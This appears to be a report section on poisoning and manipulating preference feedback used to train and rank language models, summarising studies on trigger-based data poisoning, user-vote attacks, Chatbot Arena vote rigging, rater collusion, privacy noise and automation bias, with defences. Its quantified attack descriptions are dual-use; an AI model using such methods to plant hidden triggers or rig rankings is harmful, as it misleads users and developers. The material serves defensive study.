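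Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with 3 percent of the preference data poisoned so that a trigger would make them mention a particular brand or political subject. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. A model's size did not reliably predict its resistance. The rise was smaller in the larger Llama 2 model (12 points for 13B, 67 for 7B) but greater in the larger Qwen 2.5 model (78 points for 14B, 31 for 7B).

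### Feedback from ordinary users

Those attackers could edit the answers in the training data, but an ordinary user can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that prompts and votes alone can change a model for everyone if the developer trains on users' votes.

The researchers simulated the feedback and used it to train Zephyr 7B, a small open model. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The table shows how often the model then chose the attacker's answer over a correct one.

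| Attacker's goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure program code | not reported | 53% |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so such a test wouldn't reveal the attack. Adding honest feedback didn't remove the effect. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73 percent of the time. This fits the finding for training documents, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

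The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model produced the insecure code in 60 percent of open-ended programming tasks, but it made false claims only when the attacker supplied far more data. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16 percent of answers contained false claims. Users may therefore find it easier to reinforce a model's existing flaws than to teach it a new falsehood.

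The main tests used a training method called KTO, which learns from votes on individual responses. With another method, DPO, the model chose the false claim only 11 percent of the time. The gap between the two results is large, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems' safeguards, which may filter such feedback before training.

### Votes on public rankings

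Manipulated votes can also mislead people who are choosing a model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. Simple classifiers could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, despite the anonymity.

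Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and the hardest took 3,125. The attacker also had to go through many comparisons that didn't include the chosen model, so moving the leader down one place took 557 votes but about 35,000 comparisons.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rank. By voting on every comparison, a simulated attacker improved a model's rank with hundreds of votes, and one model rose 15 places in a longer run. Both teams tested their attacks offline, and in January 2025 the site's operators knew of no real attempt.

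### Limits on each person's influence

Limiting how much feedback each account can give makes these attacks harder. If an account can make only 100 comparisons, an attacker who needs 35,000 must obtain 350 accounts. Requiring a phone number makes each account more expensive to obtain. Similarly, if the developer trains on at most ten votes per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned examples in *LLM Hypnosis*. But this cap also discards some votes from honest users who vote often, and it does little against an attacker who can recruit enough people.

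The leaderboard study also tested software that looks for unusual voting patterns. It caught attackers who voted at random between models they didn't care about, but not those who copied the public ranking. When the site published a slightly altered ranking, the software could detect the copiers too. Larger alterations helped it catch more attackers but made the ranking less useful.

### Test questions and agreement

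Developers can test raters by mixing in questions with known answers. In the ten-rater example, the clinicians who always answer wrongly would fail at once. Without them, the remaining seven would be right about 97 percent of the time.

The developer can also weight the votes. If a rater is right with probability $p$ and mistakes are independent, the best weight is

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who guesses gets zero.

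Raters who collude can pass an accuracy test if they answer wrongly on only a small share of cases. Suppose honest raters are right on 80 percent of scans, and the colluders do equally well except on scans of young women, which make up 5 percent of the total and which they always get wrong. The colluders would then be right 76 percent of the time. An honest rater's score on 100 test scans typically varies by about four points either way, so 76 looks normal. If the test contains no scans of young women, the colluders' results won't differ from anyone else's.

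Many questions put to raters, such as which of two answers is more tactful, have no known correct answer. In these cases, developers can give more weight to raters who usually agree with the group, but this can discount a minority that is right.

Suppose three colluders answer wrongly on a fifth of the scans. They win some of those votes, so they match the group's answer about 70 percent of the time. Suppose instead that two of the ten clinicians specialize in children's lungs, and the other eight wrongly outvote them on every child's scan, also a fifth of the total. The specialists match the group only 64 percent of the time. A filter with a 65 percent cut-off would remove the specialists and keep the colluders.

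A better way to find collusion is to look for raters who make the same mistakes. Two honest clinicians who are each wrong 20 percent of the time should both be wrong on about 4 percent of scans, while the colluders would both be wrong on about 23 percent. But two specialists who both disagree with the other raters would produce the same pattern, so the hospitals would have to compare the disputed scans with later confirmed diagnoses before excluding anyone. Questions of taste or offence have no confirmed answer to check against, so the developer has to decide whose judgement should count.

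### Private ratings

Ratings can reveal a person's opinions, health worries or attitude to money. Randomised response protects them by sometimes reversing a rating before it leaves the rater's device. For a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, the device reports the true choice with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

With a privacy budget of 1, each rater's device reverses 27 percent of ratings. Nobody can be sure what a particular rater chose, but the developer can correct the total. If 600 of 1,000 raters prefer answer A, about 546 reports will favour it. Because the developer knows how often the devices reverse a rating, it can work back from 546 to about 600.

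This protection also hides colluders. At this budget, the developer would need nearly seven times as many test questions to distinguish a rater who is right 76 percent of the time from one who is right 80 percent. If the developer also stops recording who gave which rating, it can't test raters or limit their influence at all. Requiring people to log in restores those defences, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, according to the leaderboard study.

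### Ratings that are both private and corrupted

Preference learning can correct for noise if the amount is known. Suppose a model predicts that 90 percent of people prefer answer A. With a privacy budget of 1, only about 68 percent of the reports should favour A, so the training program compares the reports with 68 percent instead of 90.

Corruption is harder to handle because nobody knows its rate or direction. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a few false ratings that flatly contradict the model can have a large effect. Squared error has an upper limit, so their effect is easier to bound. A developer can instead filter the ratings before training, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes for ratings from ordinary users.

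When ratings are both private and corrupted, the order matters. Suppose an attacker changes 100 of the 600 ratings for A to B before the devices randomise them. The developer's estimate falls from 60 to 50 percent. If the attacker instead changes 100 reports after randomisation, the correction for noise magnifies the damage by

$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

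| Privacy budget | Magnification | Estimate, changed before | Estimate, changed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 50% | 47% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 50% | 19% |

An attacker could make the later change by tampering with stored reports or by altering the app on a rater's device so that it skips the randomisation.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, derived guarantees for RLHF and DPO with the same difference, assuming simple linear models. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, proved stronger guarantees for more general models. With $n$ ratings, of which a share $\alpha$ is corrupt, the guaranteed loss in the quality of the model's answers is roughly proportional to

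$$\frac{c(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{n}} + \alpha \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{n}} + c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha$$

The left-hand formula applies when the corruption comes before randomisation, and the right-hand one when it comes after. In both cases, collecting more ratings reduces the loss of accuracy from privacy protection but not the harm from corruption.

The earlier guarantee for general models grew with the square root of $\alpha$, so 1 percent corruption counted as 10 percent. Weng and colleagues showed that the existing algorithm already did better. It doesn't need to know the order or the amount of corruption. They also proved the same pattern for models that keep learning from new ratings. However, the formulas leave out a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of reward scores, so they are better for comparing situations than for predicting the damage to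 a real model.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 Large, using 1,697 invented choices between risky and cautious financial advice. They corrupted 10 percent of the ratings, then had another language model compare the trained model's outputs with those from before preference training. With a budget of 0.5, the trained model won 64.4 percent of comparisons when corruption came first and 58.6 percent when it came second. With a budget of 1, it won 69.6 and 65.4 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

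The developer can avoid the magnification by collecting the ratings without noise on a trusted server and adding noise during training. *SquareχPO* (2025) notes that false ratings can then enter only before the privacy protection is applied. However, the raters have to trust the server with their real opinions.

### Human review as a safeguard

A reviewer can catch attacks that fool a model. A change too small to see may make the model miss a patient's pneumonia, but a radiologist who looks at the scan will still see the disease. However, reviewing cases one at a time can't reveal that someone is extracting training data or that the model misses more cases in women than in men.

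Reviewers also tend to defer to the machine, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the machine failed to flag. An attacker who makes the model label ill patients as healthy relies on the reviewer missing them too. Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 80 percent of pneumonia cases. If they accept the model's answer in 70 percent of cases without properly examining the scan, they will catch only 24 percent of the cases the attacker hides.

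The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. People corrected fewer of its mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Expertise doesn't fully protect against this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

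Automation bias may be weaker in real work than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though its references list one of the nine twice. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own work found much weaker evidence or none. That is encouraging for the hospitals, but these studies looked at ordinary AI mistakes, and an attacker can choose the cases that reviewers are least likely to question.

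Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. But the radiologist then has to read every scan in full, which loses much of the time the model was meant to save. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone. They may still help with bias, since *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports fairer decisions in a test on parole cases.

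*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends giving reviewers a manageable workload, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the model. The audit matters especially for the ten hospitals, because their monthly training uses clinicians' corrections. When a radiologist accepts a wrong answer, the model gets no correction to learn from. Checking some of the accepted answers against later confirmed diagnoses would recover some of these missing corrections.
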